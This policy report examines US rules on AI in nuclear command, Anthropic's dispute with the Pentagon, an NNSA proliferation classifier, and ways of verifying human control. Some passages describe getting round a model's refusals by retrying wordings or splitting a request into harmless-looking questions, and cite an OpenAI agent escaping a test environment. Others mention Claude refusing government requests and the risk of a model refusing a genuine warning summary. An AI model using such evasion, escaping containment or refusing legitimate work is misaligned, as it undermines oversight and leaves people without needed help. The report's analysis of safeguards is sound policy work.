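The Biden White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) barred agencies from using AI to take the human out of the loop in any action "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to begin or end nuclear use. The framework set rules for implementing Biden's National Security Memorandum 25. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already made the same commitment, but the framework made it an instruction to the agencies responsible for carrying it out.

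The framework had a weakness because it only prohibited using AI "with the intent or purpose to" do the things on its list. Suppose a command centre buys software that summarises warning data in five seconds instead of a minute, and officers who used to read the separate reports now see only the summary. This removes a person from a step that informs the president, but the purchase might not have violated the rule, since its purpose was speed.

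Each agency's chief AI officer could waive the framework's testing and oversight requirements for up to a year and renew the waiver, but these waivers did not cover the prohibited uses.

The framework also prohibited agencies from circulating intelligence analysis "based solely on AI outputs" without clearly warning readers. No one had formally rescinded the framework in spring 2026, when the false report about the Chinese ship went out. Whether the analyst broke the rule depends on how "solely" is interpreted, because the chatbot had worked from real signals intelligence. The case suggests that such a rule has little effect if analysts don't know about it or nobody checks their reports.

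On 5 June 2026, Trump signed the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), usually called NSPM-11. It orders agencies to adopt AI faster and "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". NSPM-11 does not name the framework, but "associated guidance" very likely includes it, because Biden's officials wrote the framework to fulfil one section of that memorandum.

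NSPM-11 does not contain the word "nuclear", but some of its general language might still apply. It requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals. One could argue from this definition that a machine may not hold launch authority, which would preserve the narrow commitment by implication.

Biden's framework required a human in the loop for the critical steps in nuclear command. That commitment is harder to find in Trump's memorandum, which defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A system that acts by itself unless a human on the loop stops it meets that definition.

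There may also be a classified nuclear rule. Trump ordered a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The White House budget office and one other body had to issue a new policy for AI in national security systems by the same date. Either document could restore the old prohibition or leave it out.

Michael Horowitz has run experiments on automation bias and was a senior Pentagon official under Biden. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Nguyen, he welcomes the memorandum's emphasis on commanders' responsibility and sees "more continuity than change." That is a fair description of the memorandum as a whole, but he doesn't discuss nuclear use, on which the public text used to contain an explicit prohibition and now contains nothing explicit. Weeks before the memorandum, the administration had told the Non-Proliferation Treaty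 conference that it would keep a human in the loop. After 5 June, no published instruction to American agencies backed that promise.

Horowitz also doubts that anyone will trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible use. Holding people responsible usually means punishing them afterwards, which is a poor way to prevent a mistaken nuclear launch.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets policy for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input. Biden's framework left such weapons to this directive. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains the directive's central requirement, that commanders and operators be able to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Citing Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, the paper notes that this does not mean manual control. A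 person can assess the situation and decide to deploy a weapon, which then operates by itself.

That reading causes trouble when applied to nuclear weapons. A leader who turned on a system like the Soviet Perimeter during a crisis would also have assessed the situation and decided to deploy it. Whether this is an "appropriate" level of judgement for a nuclear launch depends on the meaning of "appropriate", which *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) says has never been clearly defined.

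The directive normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before anyone uses it in operations. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this requirement for an "urgent military need". Congress can't block a waiver, but since the 2026 NDAA the Pentagon has had to report each one to the defence committees within 30 days, in an unclassified notice that gives the reason and the expected duration.

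Most of the AI discussed for nuclear command would never go through this review, because Northrop's satellite filter and models that draft war plans or summarise intelligence don't attack anything. The directive would cover an automatic launch system, which almost nobody wants, but not the tools that militaries are buying.

Congress has ordered a broader assessment of the Pentagon's AI systems, but it may also miss tools used for nuclear warning. The 2026 act requires the department to finish assessing its "major" AI systems by January 2028, and defines these as systems with at least 500 users a year. Basumallik and colleagues worry that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. For example, a tool that 60 officers used to judge missile tracks would not be major under this definition, however important their judgments were.

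In NSPM-11, Trump ordered the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. Hegseth had already told his department in January to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Horowitz considers an update reasonable, given how fast the technology changes, but says everything depends on what it changes. The NDAA for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons.

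### Codes, keys and two people

The oldest American rules that bear on AI in nuclear command are the Pentagon's nuclear surety standards, which don't mention AI. They have long required positive measures to prevent anyone from deliberately arming or launching a nuclear weapon without orders from a proper authority, and separate measures to prevent accidental arming or launch. Sealed codes, paired crews and electronic locks on the weapons all help meet these standards, and they work the same way whether an unauthorised order comes from a rogue officer, a hacker or a faulty program.

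An AI agent that gained access to a command network and tried to start a war would still need the right codes, and two crew members would have to act on its message. Imitating a general's voice on the telephone wouldn't get around either requirement. These rules protect against an unauthorised launch better than anything in section 1638 or NSPM-11 because they rely on physical barriers and require people to act. However, they can't stop a valid order based on false information.

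Automation could also weaken the rules without breaking them. The two-person rule works because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake or join the same plot. If the military replaced one crew member with software, a single person might be able to launch by deceiving the program. If it replaced both with copies of the same program, one flaw would defeat both checks. Section 1638 probably matters most here, because automating the crews would conflict directly with the principle of positive human action.

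### What applies at the weapons laboratories

For a while, White House rules were stricter for AI in nuclear command than for AI in nuclear science. The 2024 framework prohibited using AI to remove a human from nuclear decisions. It classified using AI to design, test or manage certain nuclear materials and devices as "high-impact", which agencies could do after taking precautions.

Under these precautions, before using a high-impact system, an agency had to write down its purpose, expected benefits and likely failures, test it in a realistic setting, and train its operators. The agency also needed a process to reduce overreliance on the system and had to list it in an annual inventory. Where practicable, someone outside the development team had to evaluate it. For a surrogate model of an ageing warhead, they would have required much of what good weapons scientists do anyway, plus a written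 record that an auditor could ask for.

The framework may not have treated warheads as high-impact, though. The item covered nuclear devices "that could be at risk of being unintentionally weaponizable", which fits a civilian reactor or a research sample better than an existing weapon. Warhead work might still have qualified under the general definition, which included any AI whose output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security.

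NSPM-11 applies the same general standard to AI in nuclear science and AI in nuclear command. Trump addressed it to the secretaries of energy and defence, and told the energy secretary to develop AI for national security missions through the Genesis Mission. It defines the "national security enterprise" to include any agency that uses national security systems. A surrogate model at Los Alamos and a filter in a warning centre must therefore both be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and meet requirements for testing and security.

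Other laws constrain the laboratories more than NSPM-11 does. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about weapon design is classified from the moment someone creates it, so a scientist can't legally paste it into a public chatbot. The law on annual stockpile assessments also imposes mandatory duties, such as red teams and reporting deadlines, which apply whether a wrong answer comes from a neural network or an ordinary simulation.

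An official who skipped the red team's review of a warhead would break the law, while one who let AI write the president's only option would at most violate a policy. The law on warheads is stricter because it regulates the checking, which people have done for decades, rather than the tool. Nobody has written a comparable law for the advice that reaches a president in a crisis, perhaps because a check that must be done in six minutes is much harder to specify.

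### What Congress has proposed

Since 2023, members of Congress have tried to turn the policy into a ban. Their proposals differ in whether they cover deciding to launch, carrying out a launch or choosing targets.

| Proposal | Key wording | Machine decides to launch | Machine carries out the president's order | Machine selects targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markey–Lieu bill, 2023 | No federal funds to launch with an autonomous system lacking "meaningful human control" | Barred | Barred without such control | Unclear |
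| Slotkin's S. 4113, 2026 | No AI "to execute the launch or detonation" | Barred only if the machine also launches | Barred | Allowed |
| Gillibrand's S. 4656, 2026 | Targeting and launch are "high-consequence" uses | Unclear | Needs senior approval | Reported ban; approval procedure |
| Senate committee's 2027 text | No AI for the "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |

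Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, both Democrats, introduced the 2023 bill. The American Institute of Physics's bill page, *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists 25 House co-sponsors, five of them Republicans. The bill relied on Congress's control over spending, which is a strong tool because officials who knowingly spend funds against the law can face criminal charges. But its stated purpose was to bar spending "to launch", and a launch costs almost nothing compared with building an autonomous launch system. A ban on developing and testing such a system would take effect much earlier, while there was still time to enforce it.

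Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would bar the Defense Department from using AI "to execute the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. A summary from her office, *AI Guardrails Act*, explains that the aim is to keep the decision "solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines". The bill's wording doesn't quite fit that aim. If a machine decided to launch and human crews obeyed it, the machine would not have executed the launch. But a trained model that helped steer a missile out of its silo on the president's order might be illegal.

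Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* is the only bill that clearly deals with targeting. Liang describes it as a ban on AI for targeting nuclear weapons. Section 3 also lists nuclear target selection among the uses that a senior official may approve, which would make sense if the ban had exceptions, or as a fallback in case Congress removed the ban.

Under the approval procedure, an official no lower than an under secretary of defence or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to confirm in writing that the system had gone through realistic testing and a legal review. The department would have to document how the system can fail, give operators a way to override it, and keep records for later investigation. These records could help a reviewer find an option that a model had discarded, as in the bunker example.

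The defence secretary would also have to notify Congress 15 days before the first use, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. But this duty covers only the first deployment of each "category" of AI, and nuclear target selection and launch count as one category. If the Pentagon notified Congress about a modest planning aid, it might never have to report a far more powerful successor.

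### The Senate committee's text

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the 2027 NDAA with an outright ban on AI in a launch decision. It was the first such ban that seemed to have a real chance of becoming law. Most of the draft's AI language follows a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The ban is one line in a text that otherwise directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the draft also directs the department to deploy AI agents "at scale and speed".

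The Coons–Reed bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, would bar the defence secretary from using AI "for the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon". The committee added detonation to the ban. The ban's scope depends on what "for" means. A broad reading would forbid warning filters and machine-written recommendations, since both are for the decision in the ordinary sense. But the bill calls for as much AI as practicable, so Congress more likely means only that a machine may not make the decision itself. The Pentagon's lawyers would almost certainly read it that way.

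Another limitation is that the bill restricts the defence secretary, while the decision to launch belongs to the president. This works for the Pentagon's own systems, because the secretary runs the department that would build and operate them, but it wouldn't stop a president from asking a commercial chatbot whether to retaliate.

The Senate's word "initiate" also leaves out decisions to end nuclear use, which Biden's framework covered along with decisions to begin it. Under the Senate wording, a machine could decide whether to continue or stop a nuclear war that a person had started. The concern is that it might fail to stop the war, since stopping too early might be welcome.

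The ban has two advantages over section 1638. The secretary couldn't waive it, because its wording is "may not" and the only exceptions are those Congress may allow in another law. It would also be easy to explain to other governments. The United States has already told other countries that it keeps humans in charge of this decision, and a law would keep that promise in force under later administrations.

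The Coons–Reed bill would protect the steps before a nuclear decision much less than the decision itself. It sets out a long review procedure for military AI, with checks before development and before fielding, but exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", which seems to include warning filters and planning models. The drafting is confusing, because other parts of the bill are clearly written on the assumption that AI outside weapons will be reviewed. If the exemption does cover such systems, software that informs a nuclear decision would get less scrutiny than an armed drone.

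Where the review applies, a verification lasts three years and also covers any "substantially similar variant" of the verified system. These rules are reasonable for a missile, but a model that developers retrain every few months could behave quite differently by the third year. The bill requires further testing after changes, but the office that would run those tests faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, according to Liang.

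Two smaller provisions in the committee's text could be more useful for nuclear command than the ban. One would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could show whether false AI reports like the one about the Chinese ship are common. The other would require the Pentagon to study whether using AI makes military personnel lose essential skills.

There is a good argument for leaving targeting out of Congress's ban, since planners might use AI to find an attack that kills fewer people, and it is hard to say where analysis of a target ends and selection begins. But the committee didn't put a weaker restriction on targeting in place of the ban. Gillibrand's approval procedure would have allowed AI in targeting while holding a named official responsible for it, and it fits the risk better than a ban or no rule.

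### Where the 2027 act stands

In its version of the act, the House of Representatives tells the Pentagon to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues, but gives fewer specifics and defers more to the department. Negotiators from the two chambers have to agree on one text, so the nuclear ban could survive, change or disappear.

The war with Iran has been a bigger obstacle to the defense spending bill than AI. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, with most Democrats opposed because of the war. Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before for the same reason. House Republicans also arranged to attach a disputed voter-identification bill to the House version.

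The November midterms, which gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, made the outcome harder to predict. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the act's future as uncertain and politically complicated. Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle it together with the defence budget, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?* (2026) reported on 28 November that Congress was still negotiating the final version, so the ban had no agreed wording.

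If the negotiators fail before the new Congress meets in January, all of these bills will lapse. Democrats wrote most of them and could reintroduce them with a majority in both chambers, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Of these texts, Congress has so far enacted only section 1638, which uses the words "should not".

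## What AI companies allow their models to do in nuclear work

A company that sells an AI model can forbid uses that Congress allows. It usually starts with a public usage policy that lists what customers may not do. A government agency can negotiate a contract with different limits, and the company may ask to review particular uses before they begin. The company can also train the model to refuse certain requests, or run a separate filter that flags suspicious conversations.

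OpenAI relied partly on review to govern the use of its models at the weapons laboratories. In January 2025 it promised "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, with advice on AI safety from its researchers who hold security clearances. It gave no criteria for the review and didn't mention a right to veto a project. These omissions matter more now that the models run on Venado, where the stated uses include studying how plutonium ages.

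### What the public policies cover

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "weapons development, procurement, or use", including nuclear weapons, and require OpenAI's approval for any national security work. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids a longer list of nuclear work, from enriching fissile material to operating a weapon. Elon Musk's SpaceXSI (2026), formerly xAI, forbids customers to develop "weapons of mass destruction". Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans facilitating violence and illegal activity but does not mention weapons or anything nuclear.

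| Company | Developing nuclear weapons | Nuclear command | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Banned | Not named, but using weapons is banned and high-stakes national security actions need human review | Case by case, for one partner and one use |
| Anthropic | Banned, including enrichment and device design | Not named, but operating nuclear weapons and planning their deployment are banned | Government contracts can change the limits |
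| Google | Not named | Not named | Possible if public benefits outweigh the harm |
| xAI (SpaceXSI) | Banned | Not named | None specific to governments |

Anthropic's usage policy comes closest to covering nuclear command. An earlier version, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, banned developing nuclear weapons and designing ways to deliver them, but didn't mention operating them. Under the current version, a planner who asked Claude to match warheads to targets would very likely break the rules. A warning officer who asked it to summarise satellite data probably wouldn't, although the summary could influence the president more than the target matching could.

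OpenAI requires human review of high-stakes actions. A leader who approves a machine's single recommendation within six minutes arguably meets that requirement, but might well fail the standard in OpenAI's separate principles for national security work. There, OpenAI writes that human judgement must be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and warns that reviewers may defer to a system or have no time to assess it. But the principles don't mention nuclear weapons, and they allow AI in targeting after closer scrutiny.

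### What the military contracts change

AI companies' public policies are a poor guide to what the armed forces may do with their models, because a contract can override the policy. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what selected agencies may do, and states that the ban on designing or using weapons still applies. But Anthropic has also said that the military used Claude to plan operations, and that the company was willing to allow its use in missile defence, which is hard to reconcile with that ban.

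OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) publishes part of the company's contract for classified networks. The Pentagon may use the models for "all lawful purposes", but not to take over high-stakes decisions that require human approval under law, regulation or department policy. For nuclear weapons, the contract therefore adds no restrictions beyond the government's existing rules.

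That creates a problem if the government changes its rules. When OpenAI signed in February 2026, the Biden framework still prohibited removing humans from nuclear decisions. Trump very likely cancelled it in June. OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and autonomous weapons rules as they stood at signing, so later changes can't loosen it. But among the published military clauses, only the one on Directive 3000.09 includes a date, and it is unclear whether the same protection extends to the nuclear rules.

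Google agreed in April to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose." According to The Next Web, the contract adds that the system "should not be used for" mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, including target selection, without appropriate human oversight. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon* reports that Google must also adjust its safety filters when the government asks and has no veto over lawful operations. The sentence on autonomous weapons is a statement of intent that Google has little means of enforcing.

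### A filter for nuclear questions

The best-documented technical safeguard is meant to keep people from using a chatbot to help build a nuclear weapon. A company can't easily test for this risk by itself, because the people who know which questions are dangerous aren't allowed to reveal why. Anthropic therefore developed a classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and its laboratories.

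NNSA staff spent a year in a secure environment testing Claude for dangerous answers. They then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that people without clearances could read, to help distinguish weapons development from talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated artificial prompts to test it, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels, and the two sides repeated the process to improve the results. Because the prompts were artificial, Anthropic didn't have to show the government its users' conversations.

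In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. All the errors were therefore missed harmful prompts. They made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of the total, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful (0.038/0.052). If there were 300 prompts, only about 81 were harmless, and by the 3/*n* rule the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 3.7%.

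Real attempts to develop a weapon are rare, so even a much lower false-positive rate would produce mostly false alarms, as with the scans for smuggled nuclear material. Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic. During a crisis in the Middle East, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running, which is encouraging, but their prompts were deliberately suspicious. Someone who spreads a weapons project over many routine engineering questions would be harder to catch, and Anthropic has not published a detection rate for real users.

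The classifier is designed to detect proliferation, not the use of AI in military command. An officer who asks a model how to respond to a missile attack isn't trying to build a bomb, so the request shouldn't match the NNSA warning signs the classifier was trained on. It might flag a Los Alamos scientist doing authorised work on a warhead, since the physics is the same as in an illicit weapons programme. A weapons laboratory that wanted to use Claude for such work would probably have to adjust the classifier or turn it off.

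### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Until early 2026, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors in classified military work. In January, Hegseth ordered his department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A senior official told Axios that both categories had a large grey area and that the Pentagon couldn't negotiate every use separately (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*).

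Neither refusal mentions nuclear weapons. Anthropic's limit would cover a system that launched missiles by itself, because that would be a fully autonomous weapon, but not a model that only writes the recommendation a president approves.

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to give way. *In its fight with the Pentagon* (Kahn, 2026) describes three threats. Hegseth could cancel the company's $200 million contract. He could label the company a "supply-chain risk", which would keep military contractors from using Claude in their defence work. Or he could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to force Anthropic to supply a model without the restrictions. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, called Hegseth's position "incoherent" because it treated Claude as both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

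Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a risk under two laws. The company challenged both designations and has had opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the designation under one law was unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the results differed because the appeals court read the second law as not requiring hostile intent, a reading the dissenting judge rejected.

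Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the judges to agree, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon and Anthropic haven't settled their dispute. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said on CNBC on 20 November that the company was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He objected to terms that rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Both bans are in Anthropic's public policy, but they go well beyond the two refusals that started the dispute. The Pentagon is still interested in Mythos, an Anthropic model good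 at finding weaknesses in software.

### The incoming missile

Michael had also asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's rule on autonomous weapons would lead it to refuse help in a hypothetical attack where hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could stop them. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates the exchange, which became part of the quarrel, to early December 2025. People familiar with the administration said Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Sources familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered an exception for missile defence.

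*The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*, a Washington Post account carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer, dates the exchange to January and describes a single intercontinental missile. In a defence official's paraphrase, Amodei replied that the Pentagon could call and "we'd work it out". Anthropic called this "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract would have allowed missile defence. The Pentagon's version comes from unnamed people in both reports, and no public evidence settles who is right. But Amodei told Hegseth in February that Claude could be used to automate missile defence, so the two sides seem to have agreed on allowing that use.

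They were right to treat missile defence differently from a nuclear launch, because a mistake does much less harm. Suppose a warning has only a 1% chance of being a real attack, as with the single sensor in the earlier example. Suppose also that a real warhead would kill 500,000 people and an interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping it. Firing the interceptor saves 2,500 lives on average (0.01 × 0.5 × 500,000), and if the alarm is false, the military has usually just wasted an interceptor. Launching a nuclear weapon on the same evidence would, in 99 of 100 cases, mean attacking a country that had not attacked.

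A defensive system can still kill people by mistake, as Patriot did in 2003. Another country might also mistake a large interceptor on its radar for an attack.

Missile defence and nuclear command use much of the same data, which is the harder problem for a contract. If Anthropic allows Claude to help interceptor crews tell warheads from decoys, officers could pass Claude's count of warheads to the president. The count would then become part of the decision whether to retaliate, without anyone breaking a rule against autonomous weapons. To prevent this, the contract would have to limit where the output may go as well as what the model may do.

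The Pentagon told the Post that its policy was still to keep a human in the loop on "all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons". In response to this narrow commitment, Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, said the question is how much AI will influence the human's decision.

### What a company can enforce on a classified network

Whether a company can detect or stop a banned use of its model depends mostly on where the model runs. For example, a planner on a classified network might ask the model to rank nuclear targets even though the company has banned this.

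OpenAI has kept unusually strong controls in its Pentagon contract. The models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates and updates the safety software, and some of its engineers and researchers have security clearances. The company says this lets it independently verify that nobody crosses its "red lines". But a filter detects only what it was designed to detect, and nuclear targeting isn't one of the red lines. OpenAI also accepts in its principles that its ability to see highly sensitive work "may appropriately be limited".

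OpenAI also argues that running its models only in the cloud prevents fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on the weapon itself. This argument is stronger for drones than for nuclear command, because a warning centre has permanent network connections. A model in a classified cloud could summarise the centre's data or draft a recommendation without running on a missile.

At Los Alamos, the model runs on an air-gapped computer. OpenAI can't monitor prompts or update the model remotely, so its review depends on what the laboratory tells it and what its own cleared staff are allowed to see. It could end the contract if it learned of a violation.

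A model's trained refusals still work on a disconnected machine, though not perfectly. If the model refuses a forbidden request 95% of the time, a planner who tries five wordings has about a 23% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.95⁵), assuming the attempts are independent. The planner would almost certainly leave at least one refusal in the logs, but the government may be the only party able to read the logs there. Splitting the request into harmless-looking questions about distances, blast and population could avoid refusals altogether.

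Code is even harder to control, because a finished program runs without the model that helped write it. The Justice Department told the California court that the designation at issue there would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a military national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

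The Pentagon complained in court that Anthropic had too much control. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov, its model for government use, after deployment. The judges found that training the model and being able in theory to supply updates were enough to uphold the supply chain risk designation. They also cited cases of Claude refusing government requests, although Anthropic later resolved them.

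On this reasoning, a limit that works can count as a security risk, but a statement of what a system "should not be used for" probably would not. The military has a legitimate worry, since people could die if a model refused to summarise a real warning because the text resembled weapons planning. An officer could work around the refusal only if the original reports were still at hand.

### Who should set the limits

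The government's main argument is about democracy, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported in the spring. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor whom Jeremy Kahn quotes, compares the dispute to Lockheed Martin selling the military an F-35 and then deciding which missions it may fly.

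Amodei said he refused because current AI isn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk, and because surveillance law hasn't caught up with what AI can do. The reliability argument is easier to defend against the F-35 comparison, because aircraft makers do tell customers how fast and how heavily loaded a plane can safely fly. A company that says its model can't reliably assess a missile attack is making a similar claim, which the military can test. The government's argument is much stronger on whether a machine should ever order retaliation, which is a political question.

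OpenAI accepts much of this argument, writing that it "is not elected", but it still refuses some uses. Seventeen former national security officials support Anthropic in a court brief described by MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They warn that companies can't keep their promises to build AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could get them blacklisted. The democratic argument also doesn't explain why the penalty had to go beyond losing the contract. Ball thought the Pentagon should simply have cancelled the contract.

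Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the rules, and the dispute has prompted several bills. Until one passes, "any lawful use" leaves most limits on AI in nuclear command to the president and Pentagon policy, because Congress has said only what AI "should not" do. A company's refusal can't substitute for legislation for long. OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the same day Anthropic's deadline expired.

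## How anyone could check that AI is kept out

If the president and the Pentagon set most of the limits on AI in nuclear command, someone else must be able to check whether they keep to them. Different people need to check different things. An engineer wants to know whether a system works as well in use as it did in tests, and a senator wants to know whether STRATCOM follows its own rules on where AI may be used. Russian and Chinese officers want to know whether the United States keeps its promise of human control, and American officers want to know the same about Russia and China.

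In arms control, "verification" means checking whether a state or organisation keeps a commitment. Testing an AI system doesn't show this, because a classifier can pass every test and still be running in a command centre where the rules forbid it.

### Does the system work as tested?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes standard tests for AI in both stockpile stewardship and NC3, with stricter oversight where a failure could lead to escalation. The tests cover three hazards. A language model can produce confident-sounding falsehoods, so testers would measure how often this happens on data similar to what the model would process in use, some of it classified. Officers may trust a model too much, so they would take part in trials while tired, distracted or under pressure. An enemy can tamper with training data or hide instructions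 in a model's input, so a red team would attack both the system and its operators.

Testing tired officers matters because the error rate that counts is the combined rate of the officer and the model. Suppose a model produces a false attack warning in 1 of 1,000 cases, and a rested officer catches 95% of these errors. Together they are wrong in 1 of 20,000 cases. If a tired officer catches only 60%, they are wrong in 1 of 2,500 cases, eight times as often with the same model.

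A realistic test can also leave out important cases. In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into a live American warning computer, which showed a Soviet attack. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that a good training tape contains exactly the sensor data a real attack would produce. An AI system that merged all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported an attack, and the usual scoring would have marked that answer correct. To catch this kind of error, testers have to include cases in which the sensor data exactly matches a real attack but none is happening, and check whether anyone looks beyond the data.

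Lin also suggests signs that a use of AI is less risky, including that people have time to review the output, that there is a clear right answer to compare it with, and that the rest of the system still works if the AI fails. A warning centre could easily test the last of these by switching off its model for one shift a month, without telling the officers in advance, and comparing their results with those of other shifts.

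The federation's memo sets no limit on how many errors are acceptable. It proposes that STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office carry out the assessments together. STRATCOM knows the operations best, but it would be helping to judge systems it wants to use.

The officials who would write the tests may not know enough about the models, and the developers may not know enough about nuclear operations. Participants in a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists called this a translation problem, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). They thought testing was falling behind the development of new uses. They also worried about "function creep", in which a tool approved for a harmless job gradually comes to be used for a sensitive one, a change that a single test before approval can't detect.

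### Does an organisation follow its own rule?

To catch function creep, reviewers need a record of what software is running and who uses it. Configuration control provides the first, because engineers record exactly which version passed the tests and allow no changes without approval. They can check that this version is still running with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns any file into a short code. Changing one character in the file changes the code, and the chance that two different files share a 256-bit code by accident is about 1 in 10^77. Comparing the running software's code with the approved one every day would reveal whether someone had replaced the software. The hash must also cover a language model's settings and standing instructions, because changing these can alter its behaviour without altering the model's file.

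Logs provide the second part of the check. If each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, nobody can delete one without breaking the chain. An auditor could then see that officers had opened a planning model 40 times in a month when the rules allowed it only for training. However, the log covers only the system that keeps it, so if an officer asked a chatbot on another network about a warning and typed the answer into a report, the warning centre's log would not show that the chatbot was used.

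Separating networks limits what a tool can reach, however it behaves or is used. The strongest form is an air gap, with no connection between the networks. Where data has to flow, engineers can install a "data diode", such as an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so that nothing can travel back. In *Beyond the Rome Declaration*, Gryazin cites the recent breach in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside infrastructure. He thinks it shows that assurances about a model's behaviour aren't enough, though he doesn't take it as evidence that a language model could penetrate nuclear command. He wants several layers of barriers between AI tools and the data or functions they aren't permitted to use.

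All these records are useful only if someone independent reads them. In the United States, several bodies could:

- **The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office** is already responsible for testing and assurance of the Pentagon's AI.
- **The Nuclear Weapons Council** approves military requirements and trade-offs for nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists wants the AI office and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to join it, because it has no members who specialise in AI.
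- **The Pentagon's inspector general** can audit the department, but the defence secretary may stop an audit that needs access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence. Congress must then hear about it.
- **Congress** can hold classified hearings, withhold money and send in GAO, its audit office.

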